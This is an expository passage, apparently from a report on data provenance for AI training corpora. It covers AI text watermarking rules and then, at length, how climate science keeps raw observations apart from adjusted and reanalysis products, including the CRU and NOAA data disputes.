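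Two other rules in the code would help an archive. A user can ask for a signed copy of a detection result, which includes a hash of the text and the time of the test. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can read old marks, and a company that shuts its detector down without a replacement must hand the detector over to regulators.

A separate European rule requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. An unlabelled news article may therefore be AI-generated without breaking the law.

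China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible labels on generated text and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Online platforms have to check for the hidden labels and tell users whether a post is generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated. A corpus builder can read these notices without a key if the crawler saves them with the post.

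California's transparency law, which took effect on 2 August 2026, requires marks on images, video and audio but not text. For a text corpus, it is therefore very different from the European rule, although Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, describes it as "very similar". This makes the European watermark the only legally required mark designed to stay with text when someone copies it, but it is also the hardest to read.

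### Open models and older text

The software that picks each token also applies the watermark, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are published, can run it with software that adds no watermark. Researchers have trained watermarks into the weights themselves. An early draft of the European code suggested that open-weight models should carry built-in marks, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, argued that the second draft's requirements for these models needed strengthening. The final code encourages but does not require developers to add watermarks at the model level.

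A new watermark cannot help with text that is already online. Most of the machine text published between late 2022 and the summer of 2026 has no mark that an outsider could read. Editing can weaken a watermark, and converting a file can remove its metadata, so a missing mark is poor evidence that a person wrote the text.

Suppose a developer collects a million new pages, half of them machine-written. Services that watermark their output produced 60 percent of the machine-written pages, and the developer can detect the watermark in 90 percent of those (both figures are invented). Deleting the marked pages removes 270,000 machine pages and about 15 human ones, but the machine share falls only from 50 to 32 percent. The detector in the earlier example cut the share to 4.8 percent but also removed 5,000 human pages.

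Watermarks could also help researchers measure how much machine text a detector misses, because watermarked pages provide a continually updated set of machine-written examples from the web. If a detector misses 30 percent of them, that is a reasonable estimate of its current miss rate for models that use watermarks, though it may miss far more of the text from models without them.

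## How does climate science keep raw observations apart from computed products?

Climate scientists estimate past temperatures from readings that people took to record the day's weather. They have to adjust many of these readings to measure a slow change over a century. They also feed readings into models that compute complete maps of the atmosphere. Nobody can tell from a figure such as 11.4 °C whether an observer read it off a thermometer, a program adjusted it or a model computed it, so scientists have to record which.

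### Why the raw readings need adjusting

Few weather stations have stayed the same for a hundred years. Menne, Williams and colleagues (2018) list some of the changes in *The Global Historical Climatology Network Monthly Temperature Dataset, Version 4*. In the late 19th century, many countries switched from thermometers on north-facing walls or open stands to thermometers in Stevenson screens, which are ventilated boxes that block direct sunlight. The older readings therefore tend to be too warm. From the 1930s, many of the main stations moved from city centres to airports, some of which were outside the warmth of the city.

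Even a change in the time of day when an observer reads the thermometers can affect a station's temperature record. Many American stations had thermometers that marked the highest and lowest temperatures since the last reset, and an observer read and reset them once a day. If the observer did this at 5 p.m. on a hot day and the next day was cool, the highest temperature in the new 24-hour period would be the one just after the reset, so the hot day would count twice. With a morning reset, cold nights can count twice instead.

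Since 1950, many American observers have switched from afternoon to morning readings. According to *Evaluating the impact of U.S. Historical Climatology Network homogenization* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2016), this made the recorded average about 0.25 °C too low. Between 1980 and 2000, many stations also replaced glass thermometers with electronic ones, which give daily maximums about 0.5 °C lower and minimums about 0.35 °C higher. Both changes make the raw readings show less warming than occurred.

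### From the original page to a merged record

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes the Global Historical Climatology Network monthly dataset, or GHCNm. Version 4 contains monthly average temperatures from nearly 26,000 land stations. It draws on an international databank that aims to keep the data from every stage of processing:

| Stage | What the databank keeps |
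|---|---|
| 0 | An image of the original document, or information about it |
| 1 | The digital file in the provider's own format |
| 2 | The same data in a common format, with provenance and version information |
| 3 | One merged record per station, combining all the sources |

A researcher who doubts a value in the merged record can trace it back through these stages, sometimes to a picture of the page where an observer wrote it.

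The databank combines 87 sources, and the same station often appears in several of them under slightly different names or coordinates. A program goes through the sources in a fixed order of priority. It compares each new record's location, name and start date with those of the stations already in the collection, then compares the temperatures. It then merges the record with an existing station, adds it as a new one, or withholds it because the evidence is unclear. Menne and colleagues acknowledge that the program sometimes makes the wrong choice.

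The team tried to exclude any source that someone had already adjusted. If a supplier has lowered a station's early readings by 0.6 °C and kept no copy of the originals, nobody can recover the measurements. The team also dropped the source files of CRUTEM, a British temperature dataset, although the databank's first release had included them. Many of those records combine two nearby stations that other sources list separately, so the program cannot place them correctly.

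Even the merged record isn't completely raw, because its values are monthly averages. Where a source has daily readings, the team calculates the average from them and leaves the month blank if more than five days are missing, or more than three in a row. The team prefers these sources to ones with only a monthly figure, because anyone can check the calculation. About three quarters of the monthly values come from NOAA's daily dataset.

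NOAA's *Global Historical Climatology Network* (2019) explains that three one-character flags follow every monthly value in the published files. One records details of the measurement, such as how many days were missing, another shows which quality check the value failed, if any, and the third identifies the source. Among the quality-check flags, K marks a run of five or more months with exactly the same temperature, which probably means an error in the record, and O marks a value at least five standard deviations from the station's average for that month.

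NOAA repeats the checks on the whole record at every update, because new data can show that an old value is suspect. Staff can override a flag they find to be wrong, and they record the reason.

NOAA publishes one file of unadjusted data and one of adjusted data. A suspect value stays in the unadjusted file with its flag, while in the adjusted file it is replaced by a missing-value code and a flag giving the reason. Anyone can subtract one file from the other to see how the adjustments changed a station's value for a given month. The folder name for each release includes the processing date, so researchers can state exactly which version they used.

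NOAA goes further than DenseOn's non-destructive filtering because it changes some values as well as rejecting others, and it publishes the originals of both.

### Comparing a station with its neighbours

The quality checks look for individual wrong values, while homogenization corrects lasting shifts, such as those caused by moving a station or changing its instrument. NOAA's method, pairwise homogenization, compares each station with others nearby. Stations in the same region mostly have warm and cold years together, so the difference between two of them should stay roughly constant. If one station suddenly cools relative to all its neighbours and stays that way, the most likely cause is a change at the station.

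Suppose a station moves from a town to an airport after its third year, while three neighbours stay where they are. The figures are invented annual averages in °C:

| Year | Station | Neighbour A | Neighbour B | Neighbour C | Station minus A | Station minus B | Station minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 10.6 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
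| 3 | 11.7 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 10.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 10.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 1.1 |

The move is hard to see in the station's own temperatures because they vary from year to year. It is obvious in the last three columns, where each average difference falls by 0.6 °C after year 3. The differences between the neighbours hardly change, so the station must be the one that shifted.

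To date the shift, the program tries every possible break point $k$ in a series of $n$ differences. It first rescales the differences to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then computes

$$T(k) = k\,\bar{z}_1^{\,2} + (n-k)\,\bar{z}_2^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{z}_1$ and $\bar{z}_2$ are the averages before and after the break. $T$ is large when the two averages are far apart. For the differences from neighbour A, it is 1.7 for a break after year 2, 4.8 after year 3 and 2.4 after year 4. Six values would be too few to establish a shift in practice, but real series are much longer, and the program compares many pairs of stations.

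By convention, the program adjusts the older data to match the current set-up, so it lowers the first three values by 0.6 °C, to 11.4, 11.9 and 11.1. In the raw data, the station's readings fell by almost 0.4 °C between the first three years and the last three, while those of all its neighbours rose by about 0.2 °C. After the adjustment, the station's readings also rise by about 0.2 °C.

The method works only if most of the neighbouring stations did not change at the same time. If a country replaced all its thermometers in one month, the differences between its stations might not change. A real local change in climate can also look like a fault. In the 2000s, a few Arctic stations warmed abruptly as nearby sea ice disappeared, and the program for version 3 of the dataset treated these jumps as errors. Its adjustments reduced the recent warming trend in the far north, which has few stations.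 In version 4, NOAA switched off automatic adjustment north of 60 degrees. It could undo the earlier adjustments because it still had the unadjusted readings.

### What the adjustments change

The program finds about 70,000 shifts in version 4, or two to three per station. Downward shifts outnumber upward ones by about 1,800. The errors therefore largely cancel out, but the raw data still understates the warming. Menne and colleagues find that the adjustments add about 0.2 °C to the warming of the world's land between 1880 and 2016 but have almost no effect on the global trend after 1970.

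The effect can be much larger in a single country. In the United States, where the changes in observing time and in thermometers both lowered the readings, the adjustments roughly double the warming trend over the past century. This has made them controversial.

Researchers can also judge the adjustments by checking whether different methods agree. A program built on different statistics from NOAA's found about 74,000 shifts in the same stations. Only about two thirds of them coincided with shifts found by NOAA's program, so an individual adjustment may well be wrong. Where the shifts did coincide, the programs agreed 97 percent of the time on whether the station became warmer or cooler. Berkeley Earth, an independent group, splits each record wherever it finds a shift instead of adjusting the values. Its method also adds about 0.2 °C of warming, nearly all of it before 1950.

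The result also depends on the program's settings, such as how many neighbours it needs and how close together two shifts can be. Menne and colleagues therefore created an ensemble by running the program at least 100 times with different reasonable settings. The spread of the results shows how much the settings matter. The spread is wide for Reno, Nevada, where the station moved several times and the city grew around it. It is much narrower for the global average because errors at different stations partly cancel out.

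An ensemble cannot reveal shifts that every version of the program misses. Most of the shifts the program found were around half a degree up or down, and very few were close to zero, presumably because small shifts are lost in the normal variation. From this gap, the team estimated that each station has one undetected shift about every 50 years, typically around 0.2 °C or less. They added random shifts like these to the ensemble so that the published uncertainty allows for undetected errors. This is comparable to estimating how much machine text a detector has missed and reporting that estimate with the filtered corpus.

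### Checking against a reference network

In 2001, NOAA began building the US Climate Reference Network, a set of stations designed to need no adjustment. The stations stand in open country, away from towns, and each has three calibrated temperature sensors that take a reading every two seconds, so a faulty sensor's readings will differ from those of the other two. The network now has 114 stations across the 48 contiguous states and has covered the country reasonably well since 2004.

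Hausfather and colleagues used reference stations to test the adjustments to records from 1,218 older American stations. They compared trends between 2004 and 2015 for 651 pairs of an older station and a reference station within 100 miles of each other. NOAA's adjustment program normally uses the reference stations as neighbours, which would have made the test circular, so they reran the program without them. The adjustments brought the older stations' trends much closer to those of the reference stations and made their month-to-month changes more alike.

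The test shows that the adjustments improve individual stations, but not that they get the national trend right, because they made little difference to the national average in those years. It also can't directly check the adjustments for the 1950s or the 1880s. Even after adjustment, the older stations' daily maximum temperatures rose more slowly than the reference network's. The researchers suspect the instruments, because the gap appears at stations across the older network. Comparing neighbouring stations can miss a fault that most of them share, so it might have gone unnoticed without the reference network.

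### Filling the gaps with a weather model

Weather stations cover only part of the world and measure only the air near the ground. Balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites add more observations but still leave large gaps. A reanalysis uses a weather model to fill these gaps and produce a complete history of the atmosphere on a regular grid.

It works in short cycles. The model forecasts the weather a few hours ahead, and this forecast is called the first guess. Software compares it with the observations for that time and moves it towards them. The result, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. For a single temperature at a single place, the calculation is

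$$x_a = x_f + K\,(y - x_f), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_y^2}$$

Here $x_f$ is the first guess, $y$ the observation and $x_a$ the analysis. The weight $K$ depends on how uncertain the forecast ($\sigma_f$) and the observation ($\sigma_y$) are. If the forecast is 10 °C, a balloon measures 12 °C, and both are equally uncertain, then $K$ is one half and the analysis is 11 °C, which is neither the measurement nor the forecast. Where no observation is nearby, the analysis is the forecast. A real system does this for many variables over the whole globe at once.

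Weather services already ran this cycle every day, but they kept improving their models. Each improvement could cause a jump in the recorded climate, as happened with temperatures over the tropical Pacific. *The NCEP/NCAR 40-Year Reanalysis Project* (Kalnay, Kanamitsu and colleagues, 1996) describes how two American centres dealt with this. They froze a January 1995 version of the forecasting system, reduced its resolution, and ran it on observations going back to 1957. They planned to keep running it on new observations so that researchers could compare recent weather with earlier decades.

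### How much of a value is observation?

A reanalysis gives rainfall and wind for every point on the grid, but observations constrain the wind far more. Kalnay and colleagues therefore sorted the variables into four classes:

| Class | What determines the value | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mainly observations | Temperature and wind high in the atmosphere |
| B | Observations, but with a strong influence from the model | Humidity, air temperature near the ground |
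| C | The model, with no direct observations of that variable | Rain, clouds, heat flowing out of the ground |
| D | Fixed values taken from climate averages | The map of land and sea |

In class C, "no direct observations" means that the system used none, even if some exist. Rain gauges measure rainfall, but this system computed it from the model. In the south-eastern United States, it produced almost twice the observed rainfall. The model tended to be colder and drier there than the real atmosphere, so whenever balloon data added moisture, the model turned the excess into rain. A researcher who mistook this rainfall for a measurement would have been badly misled. Checking its class would have shown the need to compare it with gauges.

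The classes are rough, and Kalnay and colleagues call them "somewhat subjective". The full list in the Climate Prediction Center's *Intercomparison of the NCEP/NCAR and the NASA/DAO Reanalyses (1985-1993)* puts surface pressure in class A in one output file, B in another and C in a third. The classes also don't vary by place or time. Upper-air wind is class A everywhere, although Europe had many more balloon launches in 1990 than the Southern Ocean had in 1960. A similar scheme for text might rate whole categories, such as news or forum posts, by how much of the writing people usually do, but a category's rating would be weak evidence about any single document.

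To judge a particular value, a user needs the observations behind it. The American centres archived every observation they used, together with its source, each quality decision, each correction, and the first guess for the same place and time. When a program corrected a balloon reading, the archive kept both the original and corrected values. It also included observations the system rejected, so a later team could reconsider those decisions.

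### How a new instrument can look like a warming trend

Freezing the model prevents jumps caused by changing it, but the kinds of observation available also change. The biggest change came in the 1970s, when satellites began to cover the whole globe. Kalnay and colleagues chose to use everything available at each date, which gives the most accurate picture of any particular day but can create false trends. Using only the kinds of observation available throughout the 40 years would have given the most stable record.

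This can happen even if the instruments are perfect and the climate stays the same. Suppose the model drifts 0.1 °C too cold in every forecast. The analysis removes part of the error, and the next forecast adds to what is left. If $e$ is the error after each cycle, measured as degrees too cold, it settles where

$$e = (1-K)(e + 0.1), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{0.1\,(1-K)}{K}$$

When observations are few and their weight $K$ is 0.2, the analysis is 0.4 °C too cold. If satellite data raise $K$ to 0.5, the error shrinks to 0.1 °C, and the series shows 0.3 °C of warming that never happened.

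The cycle resembles recursive training. Without observations, the error would grow by 0.1 °C per cycle until the model settled into its own climate. A steady supply of observations keeps the error bounded, much as fresh human text does in Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula. But the size of the error depends on how much new data there is, so a change in the amount of data can look like a real change in the climate.

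Bengtsson, Hagemann and Hodges (2004), in *Can climate trends be calculated from reanalysis data?*, found such an effect in ERA-40, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA-40 showed the lower atmosphere warming by 0.14 °C per decade between 1958 and 2001. The team reran three recent seasons without satellite data to imitate the observations available in the 1960s. The atmosphere in the reruns was 0.16 °C colder, which suggested that the early part of ERA-40 was too cold by about that much. Correcting for this reduced the trend to 0.10 °C per decade.

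The effect on other quantities was larger. The trend in water vapour fell from 0.41 to 0.16 mm per decade. The energy of the winds had jumped in 1979, when the new observing system began, but showed no significant trend before or after. In the runs without satellites, this energy was about 4 percent lower, close to the size of the jump, so the apparent increase was probably an artefact. Three seasons are a small sample, and the researchers treat the correction as preliminary.

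Kalnay and colleagues had already planned such parallel runs, with at least one year of reanalysis produced both with and without each major new instrument. In an early test, leaving out satellite data made almost no difference to daily weather patterns in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Around Antarctica, however, the version without satellite data reproduced only 40 to 80 percent of the day-to-day variation. Researchers can make these comparisons only if they can identify every observation from a given instrument in the archive.

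A reanalysis can also pick up a false trend from outside data. ERA-Interim, ECMWF's next reanalysis, took its sea temperatures from outside sources, and in January 2002 it switched to one that was about 0.1 °C cooler. Simmons, Berrisford and colleagues (2017), in *A reassessment of temperature variations and trends from global reanalyses*, correct for this by lowering the earlier temperatures over the sea by 0.1 °C. Without that correction, global warming between 1998 and 2012 would appear 0.05 °C per decade slower. They could make the correction because they knew when the source had changed. Sea temperature maps are computed products, so this is a problem of lineage, like Olmo 3's indirect dependence on Llama.

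Reanalyses can still give good trends where observations are plentiful. In *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network*, Vose, Applequist and colleagues (2012) found that the adjusted U.S. station data showed warming of 0.327 °C per decade between 1979 and 2008, compared with an average of 0.342 °C in six reanalyses. The trend in the raw station data is significantly lower, according to Hausfather and colleagues, so the agreement is further evidence for the adjustments.

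### Should a model get raw or adjusted data?

Since adjusted data is usually better than raw data, it might seem sensible to feed only adjusted data into a reanalysis. Thorne and Vose (2010), in *Reanalyses Suitable for Characterizing Long-Term Trends*, argue against this as a long-term solution. They describe the output $R$ as

$$R = t + f(O_e, M_e, A_e, B_e)$$

where $t$ is the true state of the atmosphere. The other terms are errors from the observations, the model, the chosen method and the previous forecast. These errors affect one another, so nobody can work out afterwards from a single reanalysis how much each contributed.

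Homogenization reduces observational errors on average, but those that remain tend to be shared by groups of stations and to last for decades. These are harder for the software to handle than random errors and more likely to distort a long-term trend. Choosing one adjusted dataset also means ignoring information that other teams' adjustments could have added. Thorne and Vose would rather give the software the raw readings and everything known about their faults. They accept that adjusted data is probably better where the raw readings are badly biased, as with some balloon temperatures.

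### What ERA5 keeps

*The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes ECMWF's successor to ERA-Interim, which uses a forecasting system from 2016 and gives hourly values on a grid of about 31 km. ECMWF archives the short forecasts separately from the analyses, so users can see what the model predicted before the latest observations corrected it. It also runs ten parallel versions at a coarser resolution to estimate the uncertainty.

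ERA5 also estimates the biases of many instruments as it runs. It sorts observations into groups, such as all the data from one channel of one satellite instrument, and calculates a correction for each group. If the model is half a degree too cold and every thermometer is right, the software could treat the thermometers as half a degree too warm. ERA5 therefore leaves some observations, called anchors, uncorrected to help stop the system from drifting towards the model's errors. A verifier that judges new text by a model's standards would need something similar, such as a set of human texts that it is not allowed to reject.

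According to ECMWF, the record it stores with each observation includes the measured value, its place and time, how far it was from the first guess and from the analysis, the quality decisions, whether the system used it, and any estimated bias. *The ERA-CLIM Observation Feedback Archive* (Codorean, Dee and colleagues, 2013) describes a public archive of these records, built so that users can assess and reprocess the observations. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation CY50R1*, the manual for a more recent version of the forecasting system, still describes a process that begins with raw data and ends with archived files of this kind.

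ECMWF also keeps versions apart. It releases preliminary ERA5 data within about five days and a final version two to three months behind real time. When ERA5 turned out to be too cold in the lower stratosphere between 2000 and 2006, ECMWF reran those years and released them under a separate name, ERA5.1.

Machine-learning models now use these archives as training data. ECMWF's AIFS, which has produced operational forecasts since February 2025, was trained largely on ERA5, which is another model's output corrected by observations in every cycle. A model trained this way can inherit ERA5's errors, especially for variables like rainfall that depend heavily on the physical model. ECMWF researchers have also built an experimental system, GraphDOP, that learns from satellite and other observations without any reanalysis. They could do this because the archives contain the observations as well as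 the maps computed from them.

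## What have the disputes over adjusted climate data shown?

Adjustments change how much warming a temperature record shows, so critics have often accused climate scientists of using them to invent warming. Other critics have complained about missing or badly archived data, and some of those complaints were right. Inquiries and independent researchers have examined several of these disputes closely enough to show which kinds of records helped resolve them.

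### The Climatic Research Unit's missing originals

The Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a small group at the University of East Anglia in England, has worked since 1978 on a global record of land temperatures called CRUTEM. This is the British dataset whose files NOAA later left out of its own collection. In 2009, CRU told people who had asked for its data that for some sites it had kept only the adjusted series, because it had lacked storage in the 1980s. The Register's *Global Warming ate my data*, an article hostile to CRU, quotes the statement at length, including that CRU did "not hold the original raw data but only the value-added" data, meaning data it had checked and homogenized.

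CRU had also lost track of where many figures came from, because it had merged new data into existing series without recording the source of each monthly value. Some national weather services had supplied data in confidence, and CRU could no longer tell exactly which values those agreements covered. This made it harder to release even the data it still had.

The Register concluded that CRU had lost or destroyed all the original data needed to construct a global record. Steve McIntyre, a Canadian blogger who had requested the data for years, expected no great surprises in the raw readings but thought other people should be able to reproduce published results.

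In November 2009, about 1,000 CRU emails appeared online without permission. The University of East Anglia then commissioned and funded a review by people with no links to CRU. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) tested the main accusations by trying to build a global temperature record without CRU's help.

The team downloaded station data from two American archives, NOAA's and one at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. For each station, they calculated how far each month was above or below its usual temperature. They averaged the results within squares of a 5-degree grid, then averaged the squares. They wrote the program in less than two days. The resulting temperature curve closely matched CRU's whether they used NOAA's adjusted data or either of the unadjusted sets.

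Russell and colleagues found no basis for the charge that CRU had fabricated recent warming. CRU had adjusted 298 of the 4,138 stations in its 2006 dataset, or about 7 percent. The upward and downward adjustments roughly cancelled out, and leaving out the adjusted stations made no significant difference to the global average.

The rebuilt record is good evidence about the global average, but it did not recover the readings that CRU had overwritten. The team matched 90 percent of CRU's listed stations to NOAA's archive and 47 percent to the other archive. The matching took some work because the archives used different identification numbers, spellings and coordinates for the same station. The team presumed that national weather services held the rest. All these collections draw on the same network of thermometers, so their agreement can't rule out errors shared by many stations. Russell and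 colleagues left the question of such errors to climate scientists.

Anyone who knows the size of an adjustment can subtract it to recover an overwritten reading. CRU described its adjustments in printed reports in the 1980s, according to the Independent Review Team's *Notes of Interviews with Prof Philip Jones, Dr. Tim Osborn* (2010). It gave away copies of the reports until they ran out in 2000, and its website was its only central store of data.

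The review was much harsher about openness. CRU had published the full station list for its 1986 dataset but had not listed the roughly 1,000 other stations in the 2006 version. The university formally logged a request for the list in January 2007, refused it at first, and released the list that October. In a 2005 email, Phil Jones, who maintained the dataset, wrote that he would delete the station file rather than send it to anyone under freedom of information law. Russell and colleagues called CRU "unhelpful and defensive". They also found evidence that someone might have deleted emails to prevent their release under later requests.

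Russell and colleagues criticised a graph of a thousand years of northern hemisphere temperatures, which appeared on the cover of a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report. Jones had added recent thermometer readings to estimates from tree rings and other natural evidence, and had cut off one tree-ring series at 1960 because it declined after that. The caption mentioned both kinds of evidence, but readers could not tell where one ended and the other began. Russell and colleagues accept that scientists may splice or shorten series, but they found this graph misleading because neither step was disclosed. A document that a person began and a model finished raises the same problem if nobody marks where the model took over.

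Another dispute arose from the loss of weather station histories. A 1990 paper by Jones and others used readings from Chinese stations that had supposedly changed little over the years. A critic later alleged that a co-author had fabricated this claim, and the paper records of the stations' histories had gone missing. The co-author's university rejected the allegation. Jones admitted that some stations had probably moved, but a new analysis in 2008 supported the paper's conclusion. The temperature readings had survived, but without the station histories, answering the accusation took a university investigation and a second study.

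Russell and colleagues recommended that CRU and similar groups publish a snapshot of the data behind each important paper. Snapshots would have prevented the review team's matching problem, because a list of stations shows what data a researcher used only if everyone can find the same readings under the same names.

### When does a public file count as archived?

In June 2015, Thomas Karl, then head of NOAA's climate data centre, and his colleagues published a paper in *Science* arguing that global warming had not slowed after 1998, as many scientists believed it had. With updated data, the estimated warming between 1998 and 2012 was 0.086 °C per decade instead of 0.039. Almost all of the increase in the estimate came from the oceans, where the trend rose from 0.014 to 0.075 °C per decade.

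The ocean record had changed partly because drifting buoys were replacing ships as the main source of readings, and ship readings tend to be slightly too warm. Suppose the sea stays at 15 °C, buoys measure it correctly and ships read 0.1 °C too high. When ships supply 90 percent of the readings, the average is 15.09 °C. When they supply 40 percent, it is 15.04 °C, so the record shows a cooling that never happened. NOAA corrected for this by raising the buoy readings to match the ships. Some critics found it suspicious to adjust the more accurate readings, but lowering the ship readings by the same amount would have produced the same trend.

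In February 2017, John Bates, a retired NOAA scientist who had been responsible for its climate archive, publicly attacked the paper. The Washington Times (2017) quotes him calling it the worst case he knew of a climate scientist failing to archive or document important data. Karl's team had put the files on a public server, but Bates did not accept that this counted as archiving, according to *Response to critiques* (Curry, 2017).

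The US Department of Commerce, which oversees NOAA, hired the non-profit company MITRE to investigate. Baggeroer, Gagosian and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration Scientific Integrity Policies and Procedures*, found no evidence that Karl's team had falsified or distorted data. The files were on the public server by 26 May 2015, before the paper came out, and two other research groups had used them successfully. NOAA did not finish placing them in its permanent archive until 17 May 2016. Bates was therefore right that the data had not been formally archived, although anyone could download it, as Karl's defenders said.

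NOAA's rules did not make clear which standard applied. Several documents covered different parts of the process without referring to one another. Bates favoured a system with six levels of maturity, in which a dataset took an average of five years to go from the first research grant to initial operational use. Few researchers could wait that long to publish. Baggeroer and colleagues recommended two levels, research and operational, and wanted publications to state which kind of data they used.

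The investigators also found that NOAA's internal review had been too light for such a controversial paper. The review involved one scientist and took five days, whereas NOAA papers that year averaged three reviewers and 31 days. Bates was the official who approved the paper, and the investigators found no sign that he had ever mentioned this in his public criticism, a point that RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, emphasised.

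A perfectly archived dataset can still contain a bad adjustment, so the new ocean record itself also needed checking. *Zeke Hausfather on Climate Science Archiving* describes how Hausfather's team did this in a 2017 paper. They built three records, one each from buoys, satellites and Argo floats (robotic instruments that drift in the ocean). Because each record used only one kind of instrument, the shift from ships to buoys could not distort it. NOAA's new record agreed well with all three, while its old one showed much less warming.

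The magazine Reason accepts this result, but points out that the paper did not cite a 2016 study led by John Fyfe, which concluded that the slowdown was real. This is a fair reason not to treat the matter as closed. But whether warming slowed also depends on which years one compares, so a better ocean record alone cannot settle the question.

### Adjustments that change from day to day

NOAA reruns its adjustment program almost every day, and in 2011 Peter O'Neill, a researcher in Dublin, began saving copies of the results. In *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* (2022), O'Neill, Connolly and colleagues compared 3,689 of these copies, covering versions 3 and 4 of NOAA's dataset. They looked at stations in 24 European countries for which they had found records of moves, new instruments and other changes. The team included critics of NOAA's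 method and researchers from several national weather services.

They expected small differences between runs, but found that most break points (the dates at which the program thinks a station shifted) appeared only occasionally:

| Share of break points | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in at most a quarter of runs | 61% | 64% |
| Found in more than three quarters of runs | 21% | 16% |
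| Within a year of a documented change | 18% | 19% |
| No documented change within three years | 69% | 67% |

At Cheb, in the Czech Republic, the program found 18 different break points over 1,770 runs. Two appeared in every run, and one of those matched a documented instrument change in April 1955. Seven appeared in fewer than 5 percent of runs. Some of the same researchers had earlier checked five versions for Valentia, in Ireland. In all five, the program failed to detect a 2001 station move, although parallel measurements showed that the new site was 0.3 °C cooler.

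These percentages make the adjusted data look less stable than it is, because they count every break point equally, however rarely it occurs. If a station had two break points that appeared in every run and ten that each appeared in 4 percent of runs, ten of the twelve, or 83 percent, would be unstable. Yet an average run would contain only 2.4 break points, including the two stable ones. The study also counts nearby dates separately. At Cheb, a similar shift appeared in 77 percent of runs on one of three dates in 2012 and 2013, but the study counts these dates as three less consistent break points.

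The finding is still a serious problem for anyone studying a single town. An adjusted temperature for 1890 can change overnight because of new data from 2021, and a researcher may have no way to tell which value is better. O'Neill and colleagues did not study the effect on long-term trends. They acknowledge that the program has done well in tests on artificial data with known errors, but those tests did not measure whether repeated runs agree. NOAA's ensemble, which Menne and colleagues created by varying the program's settings, measures a related uncertainty but not the effect of each day's new data.

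Other evidence suggests that the adjustments are more reliable when taken together. Cowtan (2015), in *Homogenization of Temperature Data*, wrote a simple adjustment program of about 150 lines and checked NOAA's results against neighbouring stations and reanalyses. He tested two ways the method might have exaggerated warming and found no evidence of either. He was much more confident about the direction of the overall correction than its size. He also pointed out that adjustments to ocean temperatures reduce long-term warming by more than the land adjustments increase it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that scientists adjust data to create warming.

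Chan and colleagues (2024) improved NOAA's method by accounting for the relationship between climate in one month and the next. Their version adds 0.16 °C per century to land warming since the 1880s, somewhat less than NOAA's does.

Some of O'Neill's co-authors make a criticism that is still hard to dismiss. They argue that if most of a station's neighbours are in growing towns, comparing it with them will add the towns' extra warmth to its record. The records would then agree more closely but be less accurate. Cowtan describes the extreme case, where someone adjusts the data until it is perfectly consistent and the result reflects the method rather than the measurements.

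O'Neill and colleagues recommend collecting more station histories and using them to check the program's decisions. In Ukraine, only 5 to 6 percent of the program's break points came within a year of a documented change. The figure was over 30 percent in a separate project where an expert made the final decision on each break point. The two methods are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that written histories and human judgement help. The study also found that more than 1,800 different datasets were called version 3, so a version number isn't enough to identify adjusted data. Labels in a text corpus could change just as often if the owner keeps updating the detector.

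### Real warming that looked like an error

Critics of adjustment had a good case in the Arctic, but the mistaken adjustments there made warming look smaller. In *Reconciling global temperature series*, Cowtan and Way (2014) investigated why their global record showed more warming between 1997 and 2012 than NASA's. They first suspected the ocean data, but most of the difference was in the Arctic, where NASA used station data that NOAA's program had adjusted.

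Version 3 of that program, as mentioned earlier, treated some real Arctic warming as station errors. Parts of Russia to the south were cooling at the time, which made the northern stations look even more out of step with their neighbours. Cowtan and Way rebuilt NASA's calculation and changed the input data one step at a time:

| Station data used | Warming north of 64°N, 1997–2012 (°C per decade) |
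|---|---|
| NOAA's adjusted data | 0.74 |
| The same, but with raw data for three suspect stations | 0.90 |
| CRU's data, only where NOAA also had stations | 1.05 |
| All of CRU's data | 1.16 |

Three stations accounted for nearly 40 percent of the difference. Satellite data and a reanalysis also suggested that the adjusted figures were too low. Cowtan and Way could trace the problem because NOAA published both its raw and its adjusted data, and because CRU had assembled its own collection without running an automatic adjustment program on it.

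A similar mistake occurred in Utqiaġvik, on Alaska's northern coast. In December 2017, staff at NOAA noticed that the town's data was missing from their monthly analysis. Arndt (2017) explains in *Alaskan North Slope climate change just outran one of our tools* that the program had flagged the last 16 months as suspect. Sea ice near the town had retreated, and the average October temperature there since 2000 was 4.3 °C higher than in the previous two decades. The program could not distinguish this warming from a change at the station. NOAA could restore the record because the raw readings were untouched. It was already planning to relax the test in the far north.

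Staff noticed the gap because they remembered how warm Utqiaġvik had been. In a crawl of billions of pages, a filter could remove something equally unusual, such as a village newsletter, and nobody would remember it well enough to notice.

Newspaper critics had suspected the opposite error. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate scepticism, responded to a story in the *Telegraph* by mapping the adjustments to stations around the world. The largest were in the high Arctic and mostly reduced the recorded warming since 1965. Publishing the raw data helped expose a real mistake and refute the critics' accusation.

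### New Zealand's record in court

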